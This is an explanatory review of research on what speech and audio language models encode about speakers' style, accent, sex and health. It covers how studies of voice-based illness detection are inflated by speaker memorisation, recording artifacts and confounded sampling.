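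The researchers then asked each model to report what the person was saying and briefly describe the tone. A script matched the replies to the styles by keyword. Some of the shortfall in the answers comes from this scoring. For example, the keyword list had no entry for enunciated speech, and Qwen2.5-Omni often called sad speech "sleepy", which is a fair description of a slow, quiet voice. But differences in vocabulary can't explain the whole shortfall. The prompt gave "whispering" as an example, yet Qwen2-Audio recognised 1.2 percent of the whispered clips, while Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 93.9 percent.

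### How the leakage ratio works

The leakage ratio measures whether a model's description of the tone follows the words or the delivery. It is built from normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0 when knowing one thing tells you nothing about another and 1 when each determines the other:

leakage ratio = NMI(answer, text) / [NMI(answer, text) + NMI(answer, style)]

Suppose a speaker says "I lost my keys" and "We won the match", each once cheerfully and once sadly. If a model follows the text, answering "sad" to both clips about the keys and "happy" to both about the match, its answers have an NMI of 1 with the text and 0 with the style, so the ratio is 1. If it answers "happy" to both cheerful clips and "sad" to both sad ones, the ratio is 0. If it answers "happy" only to the cheerful clip about the match, its answers depend equally on the words and the delivery, and the ratio is 0.5.

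By this measure, Qwen2-Audio followed the words almost completely. Chroma came close, and labeled the tone of "Go to hell!" as "angry" in all seven speaking styles, including laughing and whispering. Qwen2.5-Omni mostly followed the delivery.

The order of the ratios is more reliable than their absolute values. Expresso has many different sentences but only seven styles, and NMI tends to be higher for the variable with more categories. When the researchers grouped the sentences into seven topics to match the number of styles, all the ratios fell but their order stayed the same. Chroma's fell to 0.318, which would make it driven by delivery. The paper's label of Chroma as driven by content therefore depends on whether sentences are counted individually or by topic. The ratios also don't show how weak both influences may be. Chroma's answers had an NMI of only 0.05 with style, compared with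 0.37 for Qwen2.5-Omni.

### Why learning to speak may keep style in play

Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni have nearly identical encoders. Style was easier to decode from Qwen2-Audio's last layer (78.7 percent versus 73.6 percent), but it influenced Qwen2.5-Omni's answers far more. The researchers attribute this to training, since Qwen2-Audio was trained to produce text and Qwen2.5-Omni to produce speech as well. Tracking the other person's tone helps a model set the tone of a spoken reply, but it adds little when the model only has to produce text that fits the words.

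This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one pair of models that also differ in their projectors and language models. Chroma's developers trained it to clone voices, yet its answers still barely reflected style, which is evidence against a simple version of the explanation. Koduru and colleagues suggest that cloning preserves style for the part of the network that generates sound but not for the part that generates text.

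They also tried to repair Qwen2-Audio by retraining only its projector, so that its output would carry more style and less content. A classifier attached to the new projector identified style with 93.3 percent accuracy. But the model named the tone correctly 18.0 percent of the time, slightly less often than before, and the leakage ratio didn't change. The researchers conclude that style and content are too entangled in the encoder for a linear projector to separate. The frozen language model may be another reason, because it never learned to respond to the stronger style signal.

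### Pushing a recogniser along a trait direction

Bourrel and colleagues asked whether engineers can make speech recognition fairer by using the speaker traits that can be read from a model. They studied Whisper, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, which all make more mistakes for some groups than for others. On Common Voice, the gap in word error rate between speakers with Indian or other South Asian accents and speakers from England was 3.2 percentage points for Whisper, 9.3 for HuBERT and 16.4 for wav2vec 2.0. In all three models, sex was the easiest trait for probes to read, followed by accent and then age. Probe scores were lowest for wav2vec 2.0.

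If accent is a direction in the hidden states, steering might reduce recognition errors by moving a badly recognised speaker's hidden states along that direction towards a well recognised group. To find the direction, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state of the group with more errors from that of the group with fewer, or used a probe's weights. They added the direction to every frame at one layer, much as Janse van Rensburg and colleagues did to change a voice's pitch. They checked whether probes of later layers placed the clip in the other group and whether the recogniser made fewer word errors.

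Twenty-two settings were rerun after a wide search over layers, strengths and directions. In nine of them, resampling the clips gave an error range entirely on the side of improvement, but no setting reduced the word error rate by as much as 0.7 percentage points. The largest gain was in HuBERT, where the error rate for Spanish speakers fell from 11.96 to 11.27 percent. This drop, measured on 36 clips, closed about a twelfth of the gap with native English speakers.

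The internal changes were much larger. In one run the researchers shifted wav2vec 2.0's layer 4 representations of male voices towards female. This raised the share of the 779 male clips that the next layer's probe classed as female from 8.09 to 99.87 percent. The word error rate rose from 36.76 to 36.88 percent, which could be chance. The effect on the probes faded in later layers, and at the last layer the probe classed 40 percent of the clips as female with the shift and about as many without it.

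Fading would explain the lack of effect in that run, but not the small effect in a similar run on Whisper. There, the shift lasted to the end of the encoder, where the probe classified 97 percent of male clips as female, up from 5 percent. Word errors fell by only 0.24 points. The Whisper run is therefore better evidence that the recogniser makes little use of this direction.

This does not prove that Whisper ignores the speaker's sex. The direction that best suits a probe may capture only one correlate of sex, and adding the same vector to every frame may not affect any adjustment the network makes for vocal tract size. Bourrel and colleagues did not repeat the test with vectors of the same size in random directions. They present the method as a diagnostic rather than a remedy, partly because it requires knowing each speaker's group before transcription.

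Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) obtained much larger effects in *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models* by steering accented speech towards standard English inside Qwen2-Audio's encoder. Word error rates fell from 26.7 to 6.8 percent for Scottish speakers and from 37.3 to 3.5 percent for Canadians. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because half the test clips were ones the model had already got wrong, and the team tried 128 combinations of layer and strength without describing separate clips for choosing the best. But Bourrel and colleagues also searched widely and found little, so the choice of settings may not account for the whole difference. Accent may matter more to transcription in Qwen2-Audio than in the three recognisers.

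### When an end-to-end model behaves like a cascade

Jayadev Billa, an independent researcher, compared end-to-end models with cascades from the outside in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*. His hypothesis concerns tasks for which the transcript is sufficient, such as sorting news stories by topic. In the notation of information theory,

I(A; Y | T) ≈ 0

where A is the audio, Y the right answer and T the transcript. It means that someone who already has the transcript learns almost nothing more about the answer from the audio. On such tasks, an end-to-end model and a cascade should give the same answers and make the same mistakes.

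A fair comparison requires both systems to have the same language model, or a difference in reasoning could look like a difference in hearing. Billa therefore paired Whisper with the language model inside each open speech model he tested. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which the two systems agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance. If two systems agree on 95 percent of items and chance would give 25 percent, κ is 0.70/0.75, or 0.93.

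Ultravox, an open speech model built on Meta's Llama, had an agreement score with its matched cascade of 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on commonsense questions and 0.75 on judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. When both systems misjudged a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96 percent of the time, usually after transcribing it correctly. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, scoring 0.54 to 0.85 on the same tasks.

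Agreement fell on tasks where the voice should help. For Ultravox, it fell to about 0.5 on sarcasm and on emotion in dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*. But voice input didn't make the open models more accurate on these tasks. On the *Friends* clips, they were right 30 to 44 percent of the time, while a cascade with a stronger language model was right 52 percent of the time from the words alone.

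Billa also found traces of a transcript inside the models by converting hidden states into words with each model's own output weights, a method called the logit lens. By Ultravox's last layer, about a third of the resulting word pieces appeared in the true transcript. Given this rough text, a separate copy of Llama chose nearly the same news topics as Ultravox (κ = 0.94), but its sentiment judgments agreed only slightly with Ultravox's (κ = 0.14). Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, found the same kind of internal transcript in models trained on mixed speech and text without any transcription task.

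His last test, which deleted information from the hidden states, is harder to interpret and gives weaker evidence than the behavioural comparison. Deleting the information that predicts the text left both Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio with almost no correct answers. Deleting pitch and loudness lowered Ultravox's emotion score only from 40.8 to 37.7 percent, and Billa takes this as a sign that the model has the acoustic information and doesn't use it. The same deletion lowered Qwen2-Audio's score from 43.5 to 25.5 percent. However, deleting random directions lowered both models to about 19 percent on the same task. That test removed 159 directions, compared with two for pitch and loudness, but it still shows how easily any damage disturbs these emotion scores.

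Some newer systems do respond to the voice. In the benchmark from *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, 11 of 23 systems acted on the audio more than the words-only cascade did. Those 11 included only one of the seven commercial real-time voice agents tested.

### A task in which the voice supplies the answer

In speech translation, a speaker trait can pass from a model's hidden states to its output. The words "I was born in Leeds" don't indicate the speaker's sex, but a French translation must use either "né" or "née". *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) compares three systems that translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian.

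In an older design that learned translation directly from speech, probes identified the speaker's sex with an average macro-F1 of 94.6 out of 100, and the system chose the right gendered form 85.6 percent of the time. ZeroSwot and SeamlessM4T instead join a speech encoder to a text translator through an adapter. Probe scores after the adapter were 61.4 for ZeroSwot and 54.0 for SeamlessM4T, and the systems chose the right form 62.8 and 53.4 percent of the time, respectively. Across models and languages, probe scores accounted for 99 percent of the variation in accuracy. This is a correlation among a few systems, and the researchers didn't alter the hidden states to test for a causal link. But the voice was the only cue, so a system that reliably chose the right form must have used it.

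The adapters in these systems removed information that Qwen2-Audio's projector kept. ZeroSwot's probe score was 89.6 before the adapter. SeamlessM4T defaulted to masculine forms, so the loss did not lead to neutral treatment. It chose the right form for only 14.3 percent of the words that referred to women.

### What unused information means

On one view, a trait that a model holds but doesn't use is a minor problem, because two people who say the same thing still get the same reply. Much of the evidence from open models supports this view. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026), six models followed the words over the voice in 78 percent of test items where the two conflicted. But tests can only show that a trait is unused on the tasks tested. GPT-4o's promotion advice, for example, varied with the speaker's voice.

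The opposing view is that voice information matters as long as it remains available, because a developer can train the model to use it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-Omni in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*. They wanted the model to recognize when a child was asking about something dangerous, such as how many sleeping pills to take. The unmodified model replied suitably to 7 percent of such questions in children's voices. The researchers left the encoder frozen and trained small additions to the language model on 9,000 synthetic recordings, which took about 70 minutes on two graphics processors. The share of suitable replies rose to 97 percent, although the training set didn't include the safety questions. On questions whose answer should depend on the speaker's sex, it rose from 15.0 to 96.5 percent. GPT-4.1 judged the replies,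 and all the voices were synthetic.

Before this training, the team's probes became less accurate at detecting age, sex and emotion from layer 7 of the language model onwards, until they were close to chance. Koduru and colleagues could still detect style from the same model's last layer with 74 percent accuracy. Both results may be right, because the teams tested different traits, and the first team used synthetic speech while Koduru's used recorded speech. Even though the age and sex signals were weak in the later layers, the model learned to use them after a short training run.

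Training also improves how well models tell speakers apart. In *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that such models were poor at telling whether two clips came from the same person, but that light training improved them substantially. In *TS-SP*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted both the encoder and the language model of Qwen2.5-Omni and reached an equal error rate of 4.37 percent. The equal error rate is the error at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common, and chance is 50 percent.

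Sometimes changing the prompt is enough to make a model use voice information. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) tested whether models could detect frustration in calls to a clinical voice agent. When the prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro to listen to the voice, it flagged 23 of 39 one-word replies from frustrated callers. With a prompt worded identically for audio and transcript, it flagged 4. An auditor who used only the second prompt would have concluded that the model could barely detect the frustration. But telling a model to listen doesn't always work. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) paired audio with conflicting text and found that asking models to attend more carefully to the audio didn't help, while telling them to distrust the transcript did.

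Anyone who obtains a model's hidden states can train a probe on them, regardless of how the model behaves. Some devices that listen for alarms or breaking glass send these internal numbers to the cloud instead of the recording. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (Chhaglani, 2026) tested four sound-recognition models of this type. Given two seconds of known speech from each of five people, a simple classifier picked the right person 43 to 72 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. Five speakers are too few to estimate the risk in a large population, but the models weren't built to recognise voices. Other attacks reconstruct the audio itself from a network's intermediate numbers, according to the review of earlier work in *How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?* (2026).

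The two views differ mainly over whom to worry about. For a user concerned about unequal replies today, the model's behaviour matters most. For a user concerned about what the company might do next year, or about a thief who copies its servers, the hidden states matter as much as the recording. The second concern has limits, because later training can't recover what an earlier stage has discarded. In *TVPara* (2026), researchers trained two models to describe speech from television series. The correlation between true loudness and the volume levels the model reported rose from 0.03 to 0.85 for SALMONN but stayed at 0.03 for Qwen2.5-Omni. The researchers suspect that Qwen2.5-Omni's much smaller adapter doesn't pass loudness on to the language model.

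## Health signs in speech under stricter testing

Researchers have far less speech data for illness than for accent or emotion. Few medical collections have more than 200 participants, because researchers must recruit patients and confirm each diagnosis. With so few people, a classifier can get a nearly perfect score by recognising the speaker or the recording session, without detecting any illness. When several teams repeated such tests in ways that prevented this, scores dropped sharply.

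### How illness changes speech

*SpeechDx* (Bhalla, Kieu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers many illnesses, sorts conditions by the stage of speaking they disrupt. The scheme comes from *Responsible development of clinical speech AI* (Berisha and Liss, 2024).

Depression affects the first stage of speaking, when a person decides what to say. It tends to slow speech, flatten pitch and shorten answers. Alzheimer's disease affects the next stage, when the speaker finds words and builds sentences, so a patient can sound fluent and still lose track of the point. Aphasia, a loss of language after a stroke or brain injury, affects the same stage.

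Parkinson's disease mainly affects the last stage of speech production, in which muscles carry out the plan. Pals and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) report in *Cross-Lingual Parkinson's Disease Severity Assessment Using Pre-trained Speech Embeddings* that up to 90 percent of patients have impaired speech. Patients tend to have a quieter, flatter voice and less precise consonants. Respiratory infections also affect this stage by disturbing airflow and the vibration of the vocal folds.

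These are good reasons to expect signs of illness in a recording. But other causes can produce the same sounds, so a useful detector has to distinguish patients from people with other conditions as well as from healthy people.

### Recognising the patient instead of the illness

Suppose a study records four clips from each of six people, three of whom are depressed. Suppose also that a model trained on these clips can tell the voices apart but has learned nothing about depression.

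If the researchers put two clips from each of the six people in the training set and two in the test set, the model can memorise that Ann's voice goes with "depressed" and Di's with "not depressed", and get all 12 test clips right. If they instead train it on Ann, Bo, Di and Ed and test it on Cy and Flo, it has no stored answer for either, so it uses the label of the most similar voice in the training set. Cy sounds like Ed and Flo sounds like Di, so the model labels both "not depressed". It gets half the clips right, but only by luck, because similar voices are not evidence of similar moods.

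In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026), Yeh, Sun and colleagues ran a full-scale version of this comparison on DAIC-WOZ, a collection of clinical interviews with 189 people, 56 of whom scored as depressed on a standard questionnaire. They removed the interviewer's speech and the background silence, which left 6,545 clips.

The researchers split each of 38 people's clips in half and used one half, 714 clips, as the test set for every experiment. They then built two training sets of 5,117 clips each. The first contained only clips from the other 151 people. In the second, the remaining 714 clips from the 38 test speakers replaced 714 of those clips. Because the test clips and the amount of training data stayed the same, any difference in the results comes from whether the model had heard the test speakers before.

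| Model | Speakers heard in training (%) | New speakers (%) | New speakers, with adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, encoder frozen | 76.75 | 54.06 | 57.59 |
| wav2vec 2.0, encoder fine-tuned | 97.65 | 58.74 | 62.36 |
| XLS-R plus acoustic measurements, frozen | 62.32 | 57.28 | 59.38 |
| XLS-R plus acoustic measurements, fine-tuned | 66.99 | 58.68 | 54.76 |
| wav2vec 2.0, all layers combined, frozen | 76.26 | 64.47 | 55.90 |
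| wav2vec 2.0, all layers combined, fine-tuned | 98.31 | 70.31 | 66.57 |

The fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model's accuracy fell from 97.65 percent to 58.74 percent, which may be only slightly better than giving every clip the same answer. Always answering "not depressed" would be right for 70 percent of the 189 participants, but the test clips seem to be more evenly split. Another model scored 54.76 percent in both conditions, with identical F1 scores, which is what happens when a classifier gives every clip the same answer. If it did so, that answer was right for 391 of the 714 clips, and the wav2vec 2.0 model got about 28 more right.

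The best model for new speakers reached 70.31 percent, but the test clips come from only 38 people. If a model tends to give all of one person's clips the same answer, the margin of error on that score is up to 15 points either way.

### How far memory explains the high score

A rough calculation shows that voice recognition alone could produce a score like 97.65 percent. Suppose that a model recognises the speaker in a share q of the clips and gives that person's diagnosis. In the rest it mistakes the speaker for someone else, who has the same diagnosis with probability s. Its accuracy is

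q + (1 − q)·s

The fine-tuned model identified the speaker in 90.95 percent of the test clips, compared with 2.6 percent for random guessing among 38 people. With s at about one half, the formula gives 95.5 percent, so a model that only recognised voices would score within about two points of the actual result.

A model that recognises speakers well does not necessarily detect depression well. The frozen wav2vec 2.0 model identified speakers even more accurately, at 95.94 percent, but reached only 76.75 percent on depression. This may be because fine-tuning can rearrange the hidden states so that voices with the same diagnosis are close together, whereas a linear classifier on a frozen encoder must use the existing arrangement.

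A classifier can easily memorise its training data when a study is small. A linear classifier that takes 768 numbers as input has 769 adjustable values. If each of 151 training speakers is represented by one set of 768 numbers, the classifier can almost always reproduce any assignment of diagnoses to those speakers, including a random one. Berisha and Liss warn in general terms that models with many inputs and few patients fit their training data and then fail on new people.

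Yeh and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut with adversarial training. They added a second classifier that tries to name the speaker from the model's hidden states. During training the encoder's numbers change so as to lower

L_depression − λ·L_speaker

where the two L terms are the errors of the depression classifier and the speaker classifier, and λ sets how much the second one counts. The minus sign rewards the encoder for making speakers harder to name.

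Suppressing speaker identity raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new speakers from 58.74 to 62.36 percent. It helped three of the six models and hurt the other three, so it isn't dependable. On familiar speakers, it cut the fine-tuned model's speaker recognition from 90.95 to 67.25 percent, but depression accuracy stayed at 94.78 percent. Even removing identity completely would not show which features of a voice belong to the person and which to the illness, because each participant gave only one interview and nobody was recorded both depressed and well.

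Some clinics might want to train on a patient's earlier recordings, as in the overlapping condition. But a model that matches the voice to a stored diagnosis would tend to repeat that diagnosis even after the patient recovered or relapsed, which is when a new assessment is most useful.

The problem also occurs outside English and this collection. *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (2026) reports that having the same speakers in the training and test data raised the F1 score for Mandarin by 0.23. The paper's own method scored 0.640 when each of 52 Mandarin speakers was held out in turn, compared with 0.622 for ordinary training.

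### Silent clips and sampling rates

Testing on new speakers doesn't remove corpus effects, and several medical collections seem to contain them.

*Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. The researchers fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on the Pitt corpus, a widely used collection of interviews about Alzheimer's disease, and got much higher accuracy than on other collections. They then tested whether a model could classify the patient from the interviewer's speech alone, and then from silence alone. They concluded that background noise and other features of the recording environment affected the results. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) report that the silent parts of the Pitt recordings alone gave nearly 100 percent accuracy.

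Jouaiti and Ma checked five more collections, two on Parkinson's disease and one each on depression, stuttering and dysarthria (weakness or poor coordination of the speech muscles). They compared classifiers given full recordings, the first second of sound, or only silence. Classifiers given only silence often did as well as those given full recordings, or better. A silent stretch might contain faint breathing, so the result doesn't prove that every score is spurious, but silence seems unlikely to reveal more about a speech disorder than speech does. DAIC-WOZ is one of the five collections. Yeh and colleagues had cut the silence out of their clips, but any hum or room noise beneath the speech would remain.

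A recording's sampling rate can inflate a model's score for detecting illness. *A summary of the ComParE COVID-19 challenges* (Coppock, Akman and colleagues, 2023) reviews two contests in which teams built models to detect COVID-19 from coughs or speech. Early in the data collection, the app accepted recordings with a low sampling rate, meaning fewer measurements of the sound per second. The organisers used no negative cases from that period because the survey's wording was ambiguous, so every low-rate recording in the contest came from an infected person. Most teams' models labelled all of these recordings positive. When the organisers removed them from the test, the score of their own cough system fell from 73.8 to 68.6 percent and that of their speech system from 72.1 to 70.9.

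### COVID-19 and the people who volunteered

The largest test of health detection from sound also concerned COVID-19. By July 2022, 93 papers had reported that software could detect the infection from coughs, breathing or speech, 44 of them with scores above 0.90. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) examined the claim for the UK government using recordings from 67,842 adults, of whom 23,514 had positive laboratory tests.

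They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen infected person a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 1 is perfect. Their best classifier, which used a recording of each person reading one sentence, scored 0.846 on a random split of participants.

That result depends on who took part. In *A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19*, Budd, Baker and colleagues (2024) recruited mainly from a survey of randomly chosen people, few of whom were infected, and from the national testing service, which they used to find more positive cases. People mostly contacted the testing service because they felt ill, so about 96 percent of the infected participants had symptoms, compared with 27 percent of the others. Among all these participants, a rule that counts everyone with symptoms as infected has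 an AUC of 0.85 without using any audio.

Coppock and colleagues built a test set in which equal numbers of infected and uninfected people shared each combination of age, sex and symptoms. The classifier's AUC fell to 0.619 on this set, and even that may overstate the effect of the virus. In an exploratory check, they replaced each infected person's acoustic measurements with those of the most similar uninfected person, and a simpler classifier still scored 0.55, down from 0.60. They interpret the remaining performance above chance as a sign of further unmeasured differences between the groups.

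A classifier that hears a cough caused by COVID-19 is detecting a real effect of the disease, but matching on symptoms is still reasonable because a questionnaire can also identify the cough. In a simulated general population where 20 percent of uninfected people had symptoms, a classifier using symptoms, age and sex scored 0.757 and the audio classifier scored 0.733. Combining them gave 0.787, so the recording added a little. The researchers note that audio could still be useful for passive monitoring, or when people have a reason to misreport their symptoms. In both cases, speakers may not want others to know about their health.

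*Sounds of COVID-19* (Han, Xia and colleagues, 2022) reported similar results on crowdsourced recordings collected at Cambridge. The AUC for detecting COVID-19 was 0.71 when the groups were balanced and no speaker appeared in both training and testing. It rose as high as 0.90 when the researchers deliberately reintroduced common design flaws, such as testing on people who were also in the training data.

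### Parkinson's disease in another room and another country

If a model has learned what Parkinson's disease sounds like, it should still detect the disease when the microphone, room or language changes. In *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?* (2026), Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues tested nine self-supervised speech models, some further trained to transcribe, by training small linear probes on their frozen hidden states. The recordings were of Spanish, German and Czech speakers reading a passage, repeating syllables quickly or holding a vowel. Every test used speakers who were not in the probe's training data.

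The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of patients and the share of healthy people classified correctly. Guessing scores 50 percent on this measure. They then compared the result of each harder test with the result within a single collection.

Replacing the test clips with a second recording from the same session lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 1.9 points. Moving between a clean and a noisier set of Spanish recordings from different people lowered it by an average of 12.5 points. The drop was 16 to 19 points, depending on the task, when models were trained on clean recordings and tested on noisy ones, but only 7 to 8 points in the reverse direction. Training on one language's collection and testing on another's lowered accuracy by an average of 16.3 points. Models trained on many languages did no better than models trained on English.

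Differences in disease stage, as well as recording conditions or language, may have contributed to the last drop. The Spanish patients had been diagnosed almost 11 years earlier on average, and the German patients about seven months earlier. A probe trained on advanced disease could fail on mild cases even if it had learned real signs of Parkinson's.

The best layer also varied by collection. With WavLM-Large on rapid syllables, the best layer was the 24th for German, the first for Spanish and the 22nd for Czech. A general sign of Parkinson's ought to appear in a similar layer in every collection.

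A final test used a separate group of German speakers with Parkinson's, dementia or neither, who performed memory and language tasks. Only nine of 540 combinations of model, task and training collection separated Parkinson's patients from healthy people even moderately, with both AUC and balanced accuracy above 0.6. Those nine may be due to chance, because with only 18 patients and 18 healthy people, random guessing would exceed both thresholds more often than that.

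All nine gave similarly high probabilities of Parkinson's to people with dementia. Age, sex and education alone separated the two patient groups with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.75. After the researchers adjusted the speech scores for those three factors, the AUC was 0.50 to 0.55. Kopar and colleagues say they lack evidence for a signal specific to Parkinson's, but they don't claim to have shown that none exists.

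A small amount of local data can restore some of the lost performance. Pals and Tejedor-Garcia sorted speakers into healthy, mild and severe groups in Italian, English and Colombian Spanish. Classifiers applied directly to a new language had F1 scores of 35 to 54 out of 100, where guessing among three equal groups would give about 33. After they added 49 clips per group from the new language, the scores rose to between 53 and 71, again on speakers the classifier hadn't heard. A hospital would therefore need labelled recordings from its own patients before relying on such a tool.

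### What the words contribute

Parkinson's disease can also make it harder to find words and build sentences, so a patient's language can provide evidence as well as their voice. Plantinga, Cordelle and colleagues (2025), in *Does Language Matter for Early Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech?*, compared the two using recordings from 208 patients and 52 healthy people in Quebec. Participants held a vowel and described a picture, in French, English or both. The 32-person test set had equal numbers of patients and healthy people, men and women, and native French and English speakers.

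With held vowels, most systems had F1 scores close to 50, the score expected from guessing, and the best reached 67.5. With picture descriptions, standard voice measurements scored 65.9 and a text model given only a transcript scored 70.5, so the words were about as informative as those measurements. Whisper's small multilingual version, which was given the audio, scored highest, at 80.8. The English-only version scored 70.1, but it may have been at a disadvantage because the recordings were in French.

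With 32 people, each person counts for about three percentage points of accuracy, so small gaps mean little. The researchers also marked pauses longer than two seconds with an ellipsis, so the transcripts contained more than words. With only automatic transcripts, which contained many errors in French, the text model's accuracy fell to about 60 percent. Still, a cascaded assistant that discards the sound may pass on some signs of illness in the user's phrasing and pauses.

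### Which signals survive

SpeechDx applies one procedure to all conditions, so its results can be compared across them. Bhalla and colleagues trained linear probes on each of 12 frozen audio encoders for 27 tasks drawn from 12 datasets. They kept the speakers in the training and test data separate, and had to replace the official split of one COVID-19 dataset because the same people appeared in both. The table gives results for tasks in which the probe separates people with a condition from people without it.

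| Condition | Whisper (AUC) | Best of the 12 encoders (AUC) | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aphasia | 0.92 | 0.97 | 42 |
| Dysarthria, two datasets | 0.91 and 0.97 | 0.91 and 0.99 | 15 and 28 |
| Voice disorders | 0.81 | 0.93 | 142 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.73 | 0.82 | 37 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.75 | 0.75 | 46 |
| COVID-19, larger dataset | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1,061 |
| Depression | 0.55 | 0.65 | 56 |

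The best-encoder column somewhat overstates performance, because the best encoder is the one with the highest test score. The uncertainty ranges are also wide for the smaller groups. For depression, the best encoder's range is 0.47 to 0.82, so the result is compatible with guessing.

Conditions that disrupt word production or the movement of the speech muscles leave the strongest traces in speech. Listeners can often hear aphasia or severe dysarthria too, so high scores for these conditions are believable. But Jouaiti and Ma found that silence alone was often enough to classify recordings in several datasets, including one of the two dysarthria datasets and the Parkinson's dataset, so scores on these may be partly inflated. For Parkinson's, the evidence suggests a moderate signal within one collection and a weak signal, not specific to the disease, outside it. COVID-19 leaves little trace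 beyond the symptoms people can report themselves, and depression is close to undetectable in a new speaker.

One result for depression points the other way. Bhalla and colleagues trained probes to separate negative from other emotions, then applied them to the depression interviews. The best probe reached an AUC of 0.74 to 0.75, higher than any probe trained on depression itself. Sad-sounding speech may be a more stable cue than anything a probe can learn from 163 interviews. However, this AUC comes from the best of 12 encoders, and people can sound sad without being depressed.

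Some apparent transfer is harder to explain medically. Probes trained on respiratory and voice disorders scored up to 0.88 on aphasia and dementia, but probes trained on aphasia and dementia never scored above 0.60 on respiratory and voice disorders. The shared factor could be general ill health or age, since older people are more likely to have many of these conditions. Bhalla and colleagues didn't test for the effect of age or sex.

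A narrower measure may hold up better than a general disease detector. *Operationalizing Clinical Speech Analytics* (Liss and Berisha, 2024) describes a measure of how precisely people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles, pronounce words. The US Food and Drug Administration gave it breakthrough status, which speeds up review but isn't approval. A clinician can check such a measure against what she hears, and it doesn't have to predict a diagnosis.

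### When someone acts on a weak detector

A detector that is only slightly better than guessing can do more harm than an obviously useless one, because people may trust it. The harm depends on how rare the condition is and what happens to the people the detector flags.

Coppock and colleagues give the example of a test that catches 65 percent of infected people and clears 80 percent of uninfected people, in a population where 2 percent are infected. Among 10,000 people, 200 are infected, and the test flags 130 of them. It also flags 1,960 of the 9,800 uninfected people, so about 94 percent of the people it flags do not have the infection.

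They also give a formula for whether such a test is worth using. If missed cases do no extra harm, the expected benefit per person tested is

π·Se·(R − ε) − (1 − π)·(1 − Sp)·ε

where π is the share of people infected, Se the share of infected people the test flags, and Sp the share of uninfected people it clears. R is the number of infections prevented by isolating one infected person, and ε is the cost of isolating anyone, measured in the same unit. With R at 1 and a small cost of 0.02, the test prevents the equivalent of 88 infections per 10,000 people. With a cost of 0.2, it does as much harm as 288 extra infections, and it would be better not to test at all.

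The same reasoning applies to depression, where the detectors in SpeechDx are weaker than this test. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to the offer of a free conversation with a nurse, but it does serious harm if it leads an insurer to raise a premium or an employer to pass over an applicant. The person affected may never learn why. Data protection law often treats health information as especially sensitive, but a false inference can harm someone without revealing anything true about their health.

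Errors can also fall mainly on one group. Han and colleagues trained a COVID-19 model on data in which most Italian speakers were infected, and it flagged nearly every uninfected Italian speaker as infected. When women made up 85 percent of the uninfected training participants, the model detected only 23 percent of infected women.

Cigna, a health insurer, put a free test online that rated a person's stress from about a minute of speech, and described it as "clinical grade" without publishing evidence that it worked. Yawer, Liss and Berisha (2023), in *Reliability and validity of a widely-available AI tool for assessment of stress*, had 60 people take the test twice within ten minutes. Agreement between the two scores was −0.106, where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean none. The scores also had no significant correlation with a standard stress questionnaire. Nearly all participants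 answered a different prompt the second time, which might explain some of the variation, but the tool was supposed to measure stress regardless of the topic. Yawer and colleagues warn that such results could lead people to seek the wrong treatment, or falsely reassure someone who needed help.

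## What voice assistants infer when asked, and when only the voice changes

Researchers train the classifiers in medical studies for a single task, but a general-purpose assistant needs no such training. Anyone can play it a recording and ask how old the speaker is or how much they earn. Deducing a trait that the speaker did not state is called attribute inference. Testing for it shows what a model will disclose, but not whether the voice affects the model's answers when nobody asks about the speaker. Researchers test that with a voice swap, giving a model the same words in different voices and comparing its answers.

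### Eight questions about the speaker

*HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 audio models about eight traits of speakers: sex, age, accent, weight, health, education, income and social class. The researchers collected 22,064 clips, mostly from videos of public lectures. An AI agent drew up a profile of each lecturer from official biographies and public records. The researchers discarded every detail the agent had only inferred, and human reviewers checked the rest against the source text. The prompt told the models to judge the sound of the voice and ignore the words.

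GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, graded the replies. Accuracy is the share of all clips that a model answered correctly, so a refusal counts as a mistake. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declined. The blind bias rate is how often a model picks each answer when the audio file is empty, which shows its default guesses.

The nine models that the paper groups as open correctly identified the speaker's sex 92.89 percent of the time on average, and refused fewer than 1 percent of these requests. The four commercial models differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified sex 93.9 percent of the time, while GPT-4o-Audio refused 63 percent of the questions about sex, 94 percent of those about income and all of those about weight.

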